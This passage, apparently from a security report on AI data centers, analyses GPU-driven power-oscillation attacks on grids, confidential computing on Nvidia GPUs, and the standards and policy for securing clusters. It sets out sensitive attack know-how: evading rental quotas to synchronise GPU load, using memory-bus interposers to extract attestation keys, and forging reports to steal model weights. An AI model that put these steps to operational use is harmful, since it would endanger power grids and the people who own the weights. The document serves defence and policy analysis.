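In the main simulation, a 1 MW grid got 90% of its supply from inverters. When 1,000 RTX 3090s switched in perfect unison, the damping ratio fell to −0.27, and a negative ratio means that oscillations grow instead of dying out. With 80% of the supply from inverters, the ratio turned negative at about 800 GPUs.

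Several assumptions favor the attacker:

- The manipulated GPUs make up about a quarter of the local load. For the same share of a 100 MW grid, the attacker would need about 100,000 of them.
- Every GPU switches at exactly the same moment. At 2,000 switches a second, random timing errors of a tenth of a millisecond cut the effect by about 20%.
- The formula printed for the simulated load, 50 + 200 sin(2πft) kilowatts, falls to −150 kW in each cycle. Real GPUs cannot send power back, so the simulated swing may be too large.

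The hardware test, with six GPUs on an 8 kW bench, raised the ripple in a UPS's internal voltage from 0.45% to 2.82%. It did not show a grid becoming unstable. In a further simulation, a European network loses 81% of its load, but the simulation starts with a loss or surge equal to 2% of the network's total load, a larger disturbance than 1,000 GPUs could cause.

Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Rented Oscillations* that a data center's own power electronics absorb most such fast changes. Ji and colleagues' measurements partly support this. The server power supplies weakened the fast components most, although the UPS turned some of the disturbance into slower distortion.

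#### Slower swings

Alexakis and colleagues study an attacker who causes power swings at frequencies up to about 5 Hz, which reach the grid. The attacker rents whole GPUs in one region, using several false identities to get around quotas, and runs synchronized training jobs on all of them. The jobs are badly optimized, so each one looks like the work of a careless customer.

With permission, researchers switched some CPU nodes of a large supercomputer on and off once a second. This moved the voltage by 0.2 volts in a laboratory about a kilometer away on the same substation, a harmless change.

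The larger effects are simulated. In a standard test network, swings of only about 5 MW pushed the stabilizer of one nearby generator to its limit, after which the generator's controls could no longer damp the oscillation properly. Based on the H100 figure above, producing such swings takes about 7,500 GPUs. In another test, the attacker controlled all 20 servers of a small cluster, and the researchers scaled up the servers' power draw to represent a 1 GW data center. A real attacker would rarely control a whole site.

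Customers can also cause the same problem by accident. In a simulated data center where three large jobs with similar rhythms made up 40% of the load, demand swung by 29%, compared with 12% when the jobs' rhythms were spread out.

### Defenses

Some defenses against power swings depend on the customer's cooperation, which a provider can't expect from an attacker.

| Defense | What it does | How a hostile tenant might get around it |
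|---|---|---|
| Dummy work in the pauses | Keeps GPUs busy while they wait | By leaving it off |
| Power smoothing in the GPU | Limits how fast power changes and how far it falls | By changing the settings, unless the provider locks them |
| Batteries or capacitors in the rack | Absorb the swing | By swinging slowly enough to exhaust them |
| Staggered jobs | Make swings cancel out | By shifting the timing later |
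| Quotas | Limit the GPUs one customer can use | By opening several accounts |

Meta runs dummy calculations that draw up to 800 W per GPU, which remove the power pulses caused by training and slow the job by less than 3%. The customer's software turns these calculations on, so the method suits a company running its own jobs.

Nvidia's GB200 smooths power use in hardware by limiting how fast power rises and falls, setting a minimum power level, and delaying the GPU's power-down. A cloud provider can adjust these settings from outside the server. The delay and ramp limits give power plants time to respond, which Nvidia says can take from one to 90 minutes. Smoothing wastes energy: in a simulation based on a recorded job, Choukse and colleagues found that a minimum of 90% of full power increased energy use by 10.5%. Short peaks can still reach 110%, so the GPU's power can vary by 20% of its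 maximum. A data center would need additional smoothing if its utility let a 100 MW job vary by only 10 MW.

Batteries waste less energy, but the storage they need depends on how long they must cover the gap between the cluster's demand and the grid's supply. If the example cluster alternates between 100 MW and 40 MW every half second, holding the grid's supply at the 70 MW average takes about 4 kWh of storage site-wide. If the job ends and the utility allows demand to fall by only 10 MW a minute, the batteries have to absorb about 3 MWh during the six-minute ramp from 100 MW to 40 MW. For this reason, Choukse and colleagues recommend rack storage for the fast swings and GPU smoothing for the ramps.

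Scheduling costs less than either. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their power swings don't add up. Alexakis and colleagues also adjust jobs that are already running, by lengthening their idle phases. This cut the power swing in their 1 GW test by 84%.

To catch a tenant who ignores the schedule, a provider has to measure power several times a second. Rack-level meters often sample once a second, and Dimmer's seven-second average would hide a 1 Hz swing. Alexakis and colleagues suggest requiring customers to declare training jobs in advance and calculating how much each job adds to the site's power swing. Their method identifies the jobs responsible but doesn't show whether a customer is malicious or careless, so limits on power swings should apply to everyone.

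Attacks through the controllers need a different defense. Building equipment should be on its own network that tenants and office computers can't reach, and maintenance firms should connect only when staff let them in. Programs such as Dimmer only need to read data, so a gateway can pass readings out of the building network and block commands coming in. The pumps also need an automatic backup that works without the network, because an attacker who gets past the gateway may leave staff only seconds to respond.

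## Confidential computing on GPUs

The defenses described so far protect customers from one another, but the operator controls almost all of them, and an administrator of the host can normally read the memory of every VM on it. Confidential computing runs a customer's work in hardware-protected memory that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. The customer can use attestation to check what the hardware is running before sending anything secret. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data-center GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

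### Three parties that distrust one another

Suppose a hospital wants a developer's language model to summarize patient records, and the model runs on a neocloud's GPUs. The hospital wants to hide its records from the developer and the neocloud, the developer wants to hide its model's weights, and the neocloud has to run code from both safely. This is an example of what Guo and Tomlinson call the "Trust Dilemma."

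Ordinary encryption protects the records and weights on disk and on the network, but a GPU needs them in readable form to compute at a useful speed. With confidential computing, they are readable only inside one protected VM and the GPU attached to it.

The hospital and the developer still have to agree on the program that runs in the VM. It might send summaries to the hospital and nothing to anyone else. Each party releases its decryption key only after the signed report shows the hash of that program. A hash doesn't reveal what a program does, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to a program with the same hash. A bug in the program could leak the records even if the hardware works correctly.

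The neocloud's hypervisor confines a confidential VM like any other, but the neocloud can no longer look inside it to see whether a customer is misusing the machine.

### A session from start to finish

The GPU's protection depends on a confidential VM, which the CPU provides. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out most of the GPU's side on an H100. They monitored Nvidia's drivers and read its patents, because Nvidia has published few details. A session goes roughly like this:

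1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware and blocks the host from most of its registers and memory.
2. The operator starts the confidential VM. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a new key that the hypervisor never has, and records a hash of the software it loads.
3. The Nvidia driver in the VM and the GPU's firmware carry out a key exchange, which gives both the same secret without sending it over the link. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
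4. The VM requests the GPU's attestation report and checks its signature and firmware hashes. It also asks Nvidia's servers whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates behind the signature.
5. The hospital and the developer check the GPU's report together with the CPU's. If both are correct, they send their decryption keys to the VM.
6. The driver encrypts data in the VM's private memory and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can also reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
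7. The GPU computes on the readable data inside that region.
8. The results return through a bounce buffer, encrypted again, and the VM sends them to the hospital over an encrypted connection.
9. When the session ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes the memory.

The link between the CPU and the GPU uses a cipher with a counter:

c = E(K, n, m)

where K is the key, m the message and n a number that increases with every message. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the same message therefore looks different each time. The receiver keeps its own count, so decryption fails if an attacker resends an old message. Each message also carries a tag that exposes any change to it.

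Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands in the bounce buffers were encrypted, but their headers were readable. A malicious host could alter the headers' queue positions and perhaps make the GPU repeat or skip commands. The time a transfer took revealed something about its size. The GPU's signal that it had finished wiping memory was also unprotected. The team reported these problems to Nvidia. None of them revealed a prompt or a weight, but the code that moves users' data is closed-source, so the team could only infer how it works.

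### What is encrypted and what is only blocked

A firewall inside the chip only stops requests that go through the chip, so unlike encryption, it does not protect against someone who taps the wires.

| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| The VM's main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted contents, some readable headers | Encrypted contents |
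| GPU memory | Readable, behind a firewall | Probably the same, but sources disagree |
| NVLink, one GPU per VM | A firewall keeps other GPUs out of protected memory | No NVLink connection to other GPUs |
| NVLink, several GPUs in one VM | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Gu and colleagues tested Hopper's firewall by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register space from the host. Confidential mode cut the share of reads that returned a value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. Nvidia has not published what these locations do. The firewall also restricts the BMC, which can read little more than the card's health.

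Sources disagree on whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, an early Blackwell model, introduced memory encryption, while *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes GPU memory as firewalled but not encrypted. The latter paper measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed, but fast encryption hardware might give the same result, and the architectural study it cites tested an H100, which is not a Blackwell GPU. Until Nvidia settles the question, a customer should assume that anyone with physical access to the memory can read it.

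HBM is difficult to probe because it is inside the GPU's package, and probing there would probably destroy the chip. Yin and Wang also ran confidential VMs on the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card whose GDDR7 memory is in separate chips on the circuit board. If that memory is unencrypted too, it would be easier to attack.

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, gives one VM all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches between them. Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted in this mode for speed. Blackwell encrypts NVLink and lets confidential VMs with one, two, four or eight GPUs share the same switches. Yin and Wang ran two such VMs side by side on a B300 server, and each could see only its own GPUs. Neither VM could check the Fabric Manager software or the routes it programmed into the switches. Encryption should keep a misrouted message unreadable, but the customer has to trust the operator to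 route messages correctly.

For the next generation, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises confidential computing across a whole Vera Rubin rack.

### What TDX Connect changes

Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's equivalent, SEV-TIO, are designed to remove the bounce buffers. The VM checks the GPU's identity and firmware before admitting it to the VM's protected area. The GPU can then read and write the VM's private memory directly, while hardware at both ends of the link encrypts the traffic. Under TDX Connect, Intel's TDX software controls which private memory the GPU may use, and the IOMMU enforces this. AMD's IOMMU keeps a table of each device's security status.

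This would make transfers faster and remove much of the driver code in which Gu and colleagues found leaks. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more planned. TDX Connect doesn't change how the CPU encrypts its main memory, so it doesn't stop the memory-bus attacks described below.

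### What it costs

Early H100 benchmarks, such as *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), showed that the GPU computed at nearly full speed and that transfers between CPU and GPU caused most of the delay. Measurements from 2026 show the same pattern, but the total overhead varies much more with the workload.

| Workload | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
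| Large model, tuned software | B300 | 1.0 to 7.5% less output | Nvidia |
| Large model, tuned software, long answers | 4 or 8 B200s | 1.5% or about 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Same model on 8 GPUs, 256-token answers | 8 B200s | 14% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Small model, untuned software | 1 B200 | 34 to 39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Mid-sized models, vLLM's default settings | 1 B300 | 13 to 28% less output | Yin and Wang |
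| Reloading a saved conversation | 1 B300 | Wait rises from 405 to 935 ms | Yin and Wang |
| Training | 8 B200s | Each step takes 11 to 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each test on one machine with confidential mode on and then off. Yin and Wang mostly ran each test once, so small differences in their figures mean little. Both teams' employers have a commercial interest in confidential computing, as does Nvidia. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but its results show a loss of 2% or less in only two of 14 settings.

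#### Why small transfers cost most

Asad and Grunseid's copy speeds roughly fit a simple formula for the time it takes to move n bytes:

t = 30 µs + n / (10 GB/s)

Each transfer has a fixed overhead of 30 microseconds, so splitting data into small pieces slows it down. Moving 64 MB takes about 7 milliseconds in one piece, but about half a second, or 74 times as long, in 16,384 transfers of 4 KB.

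After each word a language model generates, the program running it reads a few bytes back from the GPU and issues the commands for the next word. Asad and Grunseid found that each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one vLLM test, a 4.5-millisecond step took 2.3 milliseconds longer, which matches the delay from about 185 commands. In a test program, recording the commands and replaying them as one batch removed nearly all of the slowdown.

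Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to small copies rather than commands. In their vLLM test, 1,138 copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. They also found that the GPU handles one program's copies one at a time in confidential mode, so software gains nothing by overlapping them. Turning off vLLM's overlapping recovered 57% of the lost speed. Both papers recommend crossing between CPU and GPU less often.

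The relative overhead of confidential computing is larger on faster GPUs. The same software lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the faster B300, because the B300 shortened the computing time but not the transfer delays.

#### Training across many servers

Training is slower mainly because of NVLink encryption. In a test on four B200s, all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a drop of 16% (the paper gives 10%). Inference slows less when prompts are short and answers are long, because most NVLink traffic comes from processing the prompt.

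These results can't be extended to a 1,024-accelerator job. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data going to another server must pass through both servers' CPUs. For a single program, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carries about 10 GB/s, a fifth of the capacity of a 400-gigabit network card. Neither team measured training across servers.

### Reading secrets from the memory bus

In 2025 three teams attacked the CPU side of the system with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They targeted TDX, SEV-SNP and SGX. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs called enclaves. The costs are the researchers' own estimates.

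| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read protected SGX memory and undermined attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted the Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and leaked secrets from SEV-SNP |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way the CPU encrypts its memory:

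c = E(K, a, m)

Here, a is the memory address, which takes the place of the counter used on the GPU link. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted data is identical. If a program writes a 0 or a 1 to one address for each bit of a secret number, someone watching the bus sees two patterns and can read the secret from their order, without breaking the encryption.

This is enough to steal a signing key. Intel's attestation signatures each use a fresh secret number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

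s = (z + r d) / k (mod q)

z is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and q is a public constant. If an attacker learns k for a single signature, everything except d is known, and d = (s k − z) / r (mod q).

Battering RAM uses an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can use one address to reach data that the CPU protects under the other. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the CPU's check for such duplicates.

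Including a counter in the encryption would stop attackers from recognizing repeated values, but the CPU would have to store and check a counter for every block of memory. Intel's SGX for personal computers did this, and Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

### From a forged CPU report to the GPU

TDX relies on SGX enclaves for attestation, as *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) explains. An attacker with Intel's stolen key can therefore sign a report for a confidential VM that doesn't exist.

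Suppose the neocloud in the hospital example attaches a genuine H100 in confidential mode to an ordinary VM. The driver in that VM exchanges keys with the GPU as usual, and the GPU produces a genuine report. The neocloud then forges a CPU report to show that the VM is protected and runs the agreed program. Both reports appear valid to the developer, who sends the key to its weights. The neocloud then reads the key from the VM's memory.

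The attack doesn't break the GPU. The GPU's report covers only its own firmware and settings, so it can't show whether the connected VM is protected.

### Is physical access out of scope?

Intel and AMD replied that such attacks need physical access and fall outside what their products promise to prevent. Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but also set a goal that interposers on memory buses "cannot leak data or code". The cheap interposers of 2025 did leak data from memory buses.

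The reply makes most sense for a large cloud company that owns its buildings. An attacker has to open a server, install the device and control the host's software, and few employees can do all three unnoticed. Confidential computing also still protects customers from a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator with no access to the building.

Confidential computing is much weaker when the operator is the threat. A neocloud that wants a customer's weights owns the servers and controls their software, so it needs only the device used for the physical attack. A government could order it to cooperate. In shared buildings, outside technicians also handle the servers. Confidential computing is meant to keep the operator out, so customers who rent from a company they don't trust lose much of what they are paying for.

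A secure building doesn't fully solve the problem either. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign reports for a machine that is supposedly in a reputable data center. A customer who checks only that the signature traces back to Intel will accept the report. Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only if it learns of the theft.

Several proposals would tie attestation reports to known machines. In *TEE Anchor*, an organization vouches for particular servers, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds evidence of the data center where a confidential VM runs. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access logs that outsiders could check. Someone still has to monitor the server room, which reintroduces some of the trust that the hardware was meant to replace.

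### Software attacks and fixes

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack uses a firmware flaw to run code on the chip's security processor, then exploits weak access controls to read the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Each firmware version has a different key, but someone with the seed can derive any of them and sign reports falsely showing that the chip runs the newest version. Updates can't change the seed because it is stored in the chip's fuses.

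Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies since 2022 that describe weaknesses in SEV-SNP or TDX, including a 2026 attack that leaks data from TDX through performance counters. Intel and AMD fix many such flaws with firmware and microcode updates. Attestation reports include version numbers, so a customer can refuse an outdated machine, unless the operator can forge the report. Commands that wipe memory used to share a key with other traffic, but newer Nvidia GPU drivers use separate keys for them.

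### Effect on the other attacks

Nvidia's confidential modes for Hopper and Blackwell assign each GPU to a single VM, so some of the protection comes from not sharing the GPU.

| Attack | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data a previous customer left in GPU memory | Stops it | The GPU wipes its memory before reuse |
| Counterfeit GPU, or altered GPU firmware | Stops it | The attestation report would not match |
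| Reading a VM's memory after escaping to the host | Mostly stops it | The memory is encrypted, but some CPU flaws get around this |
| Spying through the BMC | Narrows it | The BMC can't read the protected memory, but can still turn the server off |
| Device hidden on the CPU–GPU link | Narrows it | It sees encrypted data, sizes and timing |
| Device hidden on the memory bus | Narrows it | It has to exploit the repeated patterns |
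| Rowhammer on the GPU | Narrows it | No other customer uses the GPU, but a hostile program in the same VM could still try |
| Timing attacks between customers | Narrows it | Customers don't share a GPU, but may share NVLink switches |
| Forged or intercepted network traffic | Leaves it alone | The customer's software has to encrypt what leaves the server |
| Malicious packages and model files | Leaves it alone | They run inside the protected VM |
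| Distillation through ordinary queries | Leaves it alone | The program answers them as intended |
| Attacks on power and cooling | Leaves it alone | Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a machine keeps running |

None of the GDDR6 cards that researchers have broken with Rowhammer has Nvidia's confidential mode, so there is no direct test of the attack against that mode.

Confidential computing can make a malicious package harder to find. Suppose a customer approved a version of LiteLLM that contained the malware and installed it in a protected VM. Attestation wouldn't reveal the malware, and the operator couldn't scan the VM's memory. The operator could still limit the VM's network connections.

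## Standards and outside checks

Attestation lets a customer check the software on one machine. It doesn't cover the staff who run the building, the settings of the shared network, or how the provider resets nodes between tenants. For those, most customers rely on outside auditors, who check the provider against general security standards.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Providers usually reassure customers with a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate, or both. Gart Solutions, an IT services company, explains the difference. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether the provider's controls worked. Controls are safeguards the provider has committed to, such as closing an employee's account on the day they leave. A Type II report typically covers six to 12 months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the provider's documented process for managing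 security risks meets an international standard. Auditors return every year and repeat the full assessment every three years.

SOC 2 has five categories, of which only security is required. Most data centers include security and availability because clients ask for them, according to the accounting firm Plante Moran (2025). The typical report therefore leaves out confidentiality, the category most relevant to a company with secret model weights.

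A bigger limit is that the provider largely chooses its own controls, and the auditor tests those. A provider with no control for InfiniBand partition keys can get a clean report while its tenants can see one another's machines. If a provider promises to install patches within 30 days and does so, the auditor will find no fault, although attackers may start using a flaw within days. Auditors also work from samples. If the RShim connection to the DPU is open on 20 of a provider's 1,000 nodes, an auditor who examines 25 random nodes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

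A tenant learns much more from the full SOC 2 report than from a badge on the provider's website, because the report describes the systems the auditor examined, the failures found, and the tasks left to customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to confirm that an AI developer's audits cover its training environments and data pipelines. Tenants should likewise ask whether the provider's audit covered their own cluster, because it may have covered only older sites.

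| What a tenant wants to know | What the report or certificate usually shows | How else the tenant could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Do former employees lose their access? | Whether they did in the cases the auditor sampled | Hard to check from outside |
| Can other tenants see its nodes on the fabric? | Nothing, unless the provider has a control for this | List the devices visible from the rented nodes |
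| Does the provider restore firmware between tenants? | Nothing, unless the provider has a control for this | Ask for the procedure, and check the GPUs' attestation reports |
| Can the rented server take over its own BMC or DPU? | Nothing, unless the provider has a control for this | Look for the KCS and RShim connections on the server |
| Can the provider's staff read its checkpoints? | Who has access to storage, if the audit covered that system | Encrypt the checkpoints with keys the provider doesn't have |

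### Where the standards don't fit

In a February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation compared the needs of AI training with widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and SP 800-53, NIST's large catalog of security controls. It concluded that the standards work well in the environments they were designed for, but that they were not designed for AI training.

Many controls rely on inspection points that accelerator fabrics don't have. An operator could therefore truthfully report that it monitors traffic entering and leaving the building while seeing almost none of the traffic between its GPUs.

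The management network is another gap. The Foundation wants operators to treat it as "Tier-0", the label for systems whose compromise gives an attacker control of everything else. That means hardening the routes to the BMCs, isolating their network, and vetting firmware suppliers.

The Foundation found that existing standards don't do enough to protect the integrity of checkpoints or control access to them. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a job that writes a two-terabyte checkpoint every hour and keeps the last 24 has 24 copies in storage, and stealing any one of them is enough to steal the model. The Foundation also found that the standards rarely call for protection against emanations, the electromagnetic and other signals that hardware gives off, except at classified sites.

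The Foundation suggests starting from the existing SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and documenting where a fabric or management network needs a substitute. For example, an operator who can't inspect RDMA traffic might log every change to the partition keys.

The study covers only sites where one company owns the data center and trains its own models there, so it doesn't examine hostile tenants or nodes that pass from one customer to the next. The gaps it identifies also exist in rented clusters, where an untrusted tenant may be on the fabric or next to the BMC network. A neocloud therefore has to address both those gaps and tenant separation.

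### NIST's draft recommendations

Guo and Tomlinson also conclude in their NIST draft that AI data centers lack established standards. Their agreement with the Foundation is limited corroboration, because the American Security Project credits the Foundation's analysis to the same Bennett Tomlinson.

The draft makes six broad recommendations:

- Protect the access zone, and log users' queries and the model's answers so that staff can spot distillation.
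- Monitor how tenants use data and models, and keep records that auditors can use.
- Combine zero trust, which means checking every request wherever it comes from, with hardware roots of trust and confidential computing.
- Require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
- Plan for failures with spare hardware and good checkpoints.
- Design security and continuous compliance checks into the data center from the beginning.

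The last item addresses a weakness of ordinary audits, which record a system's state at one time, while an AI data center changes constantly. But the advice is general, and the draft gives no settings for fabric keys or BMC networks. Zero trust is also hard to apply to RDMA because network cards don't verify who sent a packet.

The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain, and personnel. An operator who followed all six recommendations would still have no guidance on tampered servers or exposed pump controllers.

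Comments closed on September 25, and no revised draft or overlay for AI data centers seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. An overlay adapts SP 800-53 to one kind of system by adding, removing or rewording controls. Guo and Tomlinson intend to use NIST's 2024 threat analysis for supercomputers and the overlay that followed it. Some of the missing subjects, including the supply chain and building systems, were on the agenda of a July workshop that NIST announced in *Securing AI Data Center*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency also plans guidance on incidents involving AI models and the infrastructure they run on. The Foundation had asked for a common list of such incidents, including weight theft and checkpoint poisoning.

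### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels based on which attackers a company should be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, with estimates of which attackers could use each one. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't specify which attackers a company should be able to stop.

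| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

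Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated in her FAR.AI talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, and that a few had perhaps begun SL4. She said none of this was public. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, also puts these companies at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is a published audit, and companies have reasons not to reveal their weaknesses. If the estimates are right, the developers could stop criminals but not the states that IAPS expects to be the most capable attackers.

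A developer that rents its servers also depends on the provider's security. The container escape that still worked at several neoclouds in 2026 was publicly documented, so the attackers SL2 is meant to stop could easily have used it.

Companies' own security targets vary. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety commitments, Google DeepMind's framework recommends, but does not commit to, RAND's security levels, starting around SL2, for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities.

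*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first part of a standard for SL5, the highest security level, written as an overlay to SP 800-53. It begins with buildings, hardware purchases and staff, which companies can't change quickly. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues argue that work must start now if SL5 is to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to make SL5 possible.

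### What policy groups propose

IAPS argues that companies will underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and national security. It wants NIST to develop a standard in phases, from current best practice up to protection against state attackers. Governments could then require the standard in their purchases and export licenses, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and investors.

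IAPS also wants public money for neglected research, such as protecting AI chips against side-channel attacks, and suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, add two program managers. Companies would share reports of incidents and near misses with the government, which could share declassified intelligence in return.

The American Security Project wants the president to designate AI data centers as the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. CISA and NIST would publish minimum standards that depend on a site's size and the sensitivity of its work, and designated sites would have to report incidents. The group estimates that closing existing gaps in cyber and physical defenses would cost $2 billion by 2030. That estimate is hard to rely on because the group's cited source is a guide to data center construction prices.

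Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, made a wider proposal in August 2026 that also covers models, AI companies and chips. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, says designation as critical infrastructure mostly brings services, often free, such as help after an attack and current threat intelligence. He predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads. Cloud computing and space companies have also asked for designation.

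### Laws that already apply

*Data Center Security*, an October 2026 client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, points US developers to reviews of foreign investment and real estate, the Justice Department's Data Security Program, and export controls. These rules mostly concern who may own a data center, obtain its data or buy its chips, and don't specify how to separate tenants or secure a network fabric. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but the developers choose the measures.

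The European Union's NIS2 Directive covers cloud and data center companies above a certain size. Where member states have put it into national law, these companies must manage security risks and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Britain classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and in November 2025 its government introduced a bill that would impose security and reporting duties on larger ones. None of these measures is a technical standard for AI clusters, but the EU already requires much of the incident reporting that IAPS is asking for in the United States.

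### Objections to a mandatory standard

RAND studied seven US compliance systems in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and warns that overly strict rules could limit innovation, shut out small firms and hurt American competitiveness. A fixed audit cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If an audit costs $200,000 a year and accelerators rent for $2 an hour, the audit takes about 1.1% of the revenue of a provider with 1,024 accelerators, and 0.01% of the revenue of one with 100,000.

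Builders also worry about delay. A two-week security check before a cluster opens would cost 1.3% of its rent over three years, which is tolerable. Redesigning a finished building would cost far more, so when a standard arrives matters as much as how strict it is. Newman argues in *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development* that technology changes too fast for regulations to specify designs, and prefers standards that industry experts agree on. Such standards can adapt faster, but the companies that help write them would also have to pay for stricter rules.

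A further risk is that providers will meet a standard's checklist but neglect security. IAPS acknowledges that attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. The risk is greatest when a standard requires documents rather than tests. A provider can quickly write a policy on tenant isolation, but it can't easily fake the result when a tester rents two accounts and tries to reach one from the other.

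### What large customers get by contract

The biggest customers set their own conditions. According to the security assessor Coalfire's *AI Governance*, leading AI companies require suppliers to hold SOC 2 and ISO 27001, along with certificates for quality management and business continuity. According to SemiAnalysis, these customers also rent whole bare-metal clusters, often limiting the provider to read-only access.

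A large customer can also encrypt its storage with its own keys and demand the right to send in its own auditors. The encryption prevents storage administrators or anyone who steals a drive from reading the data. However, the keys are still in the servers' memory while a job runs, and the provider usually controls the BMCs. It is unclear how common customer-held keys and audit rights are, because the contracts are rarely public. Nvidia, however, has published its terms for the clouds it rents from.

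Renting a whole cluster also gives the customer more security work. Cisco, which sells security products to such customers, says the bare-metal provider looks after the building, hardware and network, while the customer must secure the operating system, GPU drivers, data and model weights. A leading developer has staff for this, but a start-up may not.

Small customers can't demand the same terms. Someone who rents one GPU all year at $2 an hour pays $17,520, which may be less than the cost of one auditor's visit. When accelerators are scarce, the provider can rent to another customer instead. Some conditions are also impossible on shared machines. The provider can't accept read-only access to a server it has to manage for several customers, and one customer's auditors might see the others' data.

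An independent test with public results would let small customers share the cost of checking a provider. The ClusterMAX ratings do part of this, but SemiAnalysis doesn't name the providers behind its most serious findings.
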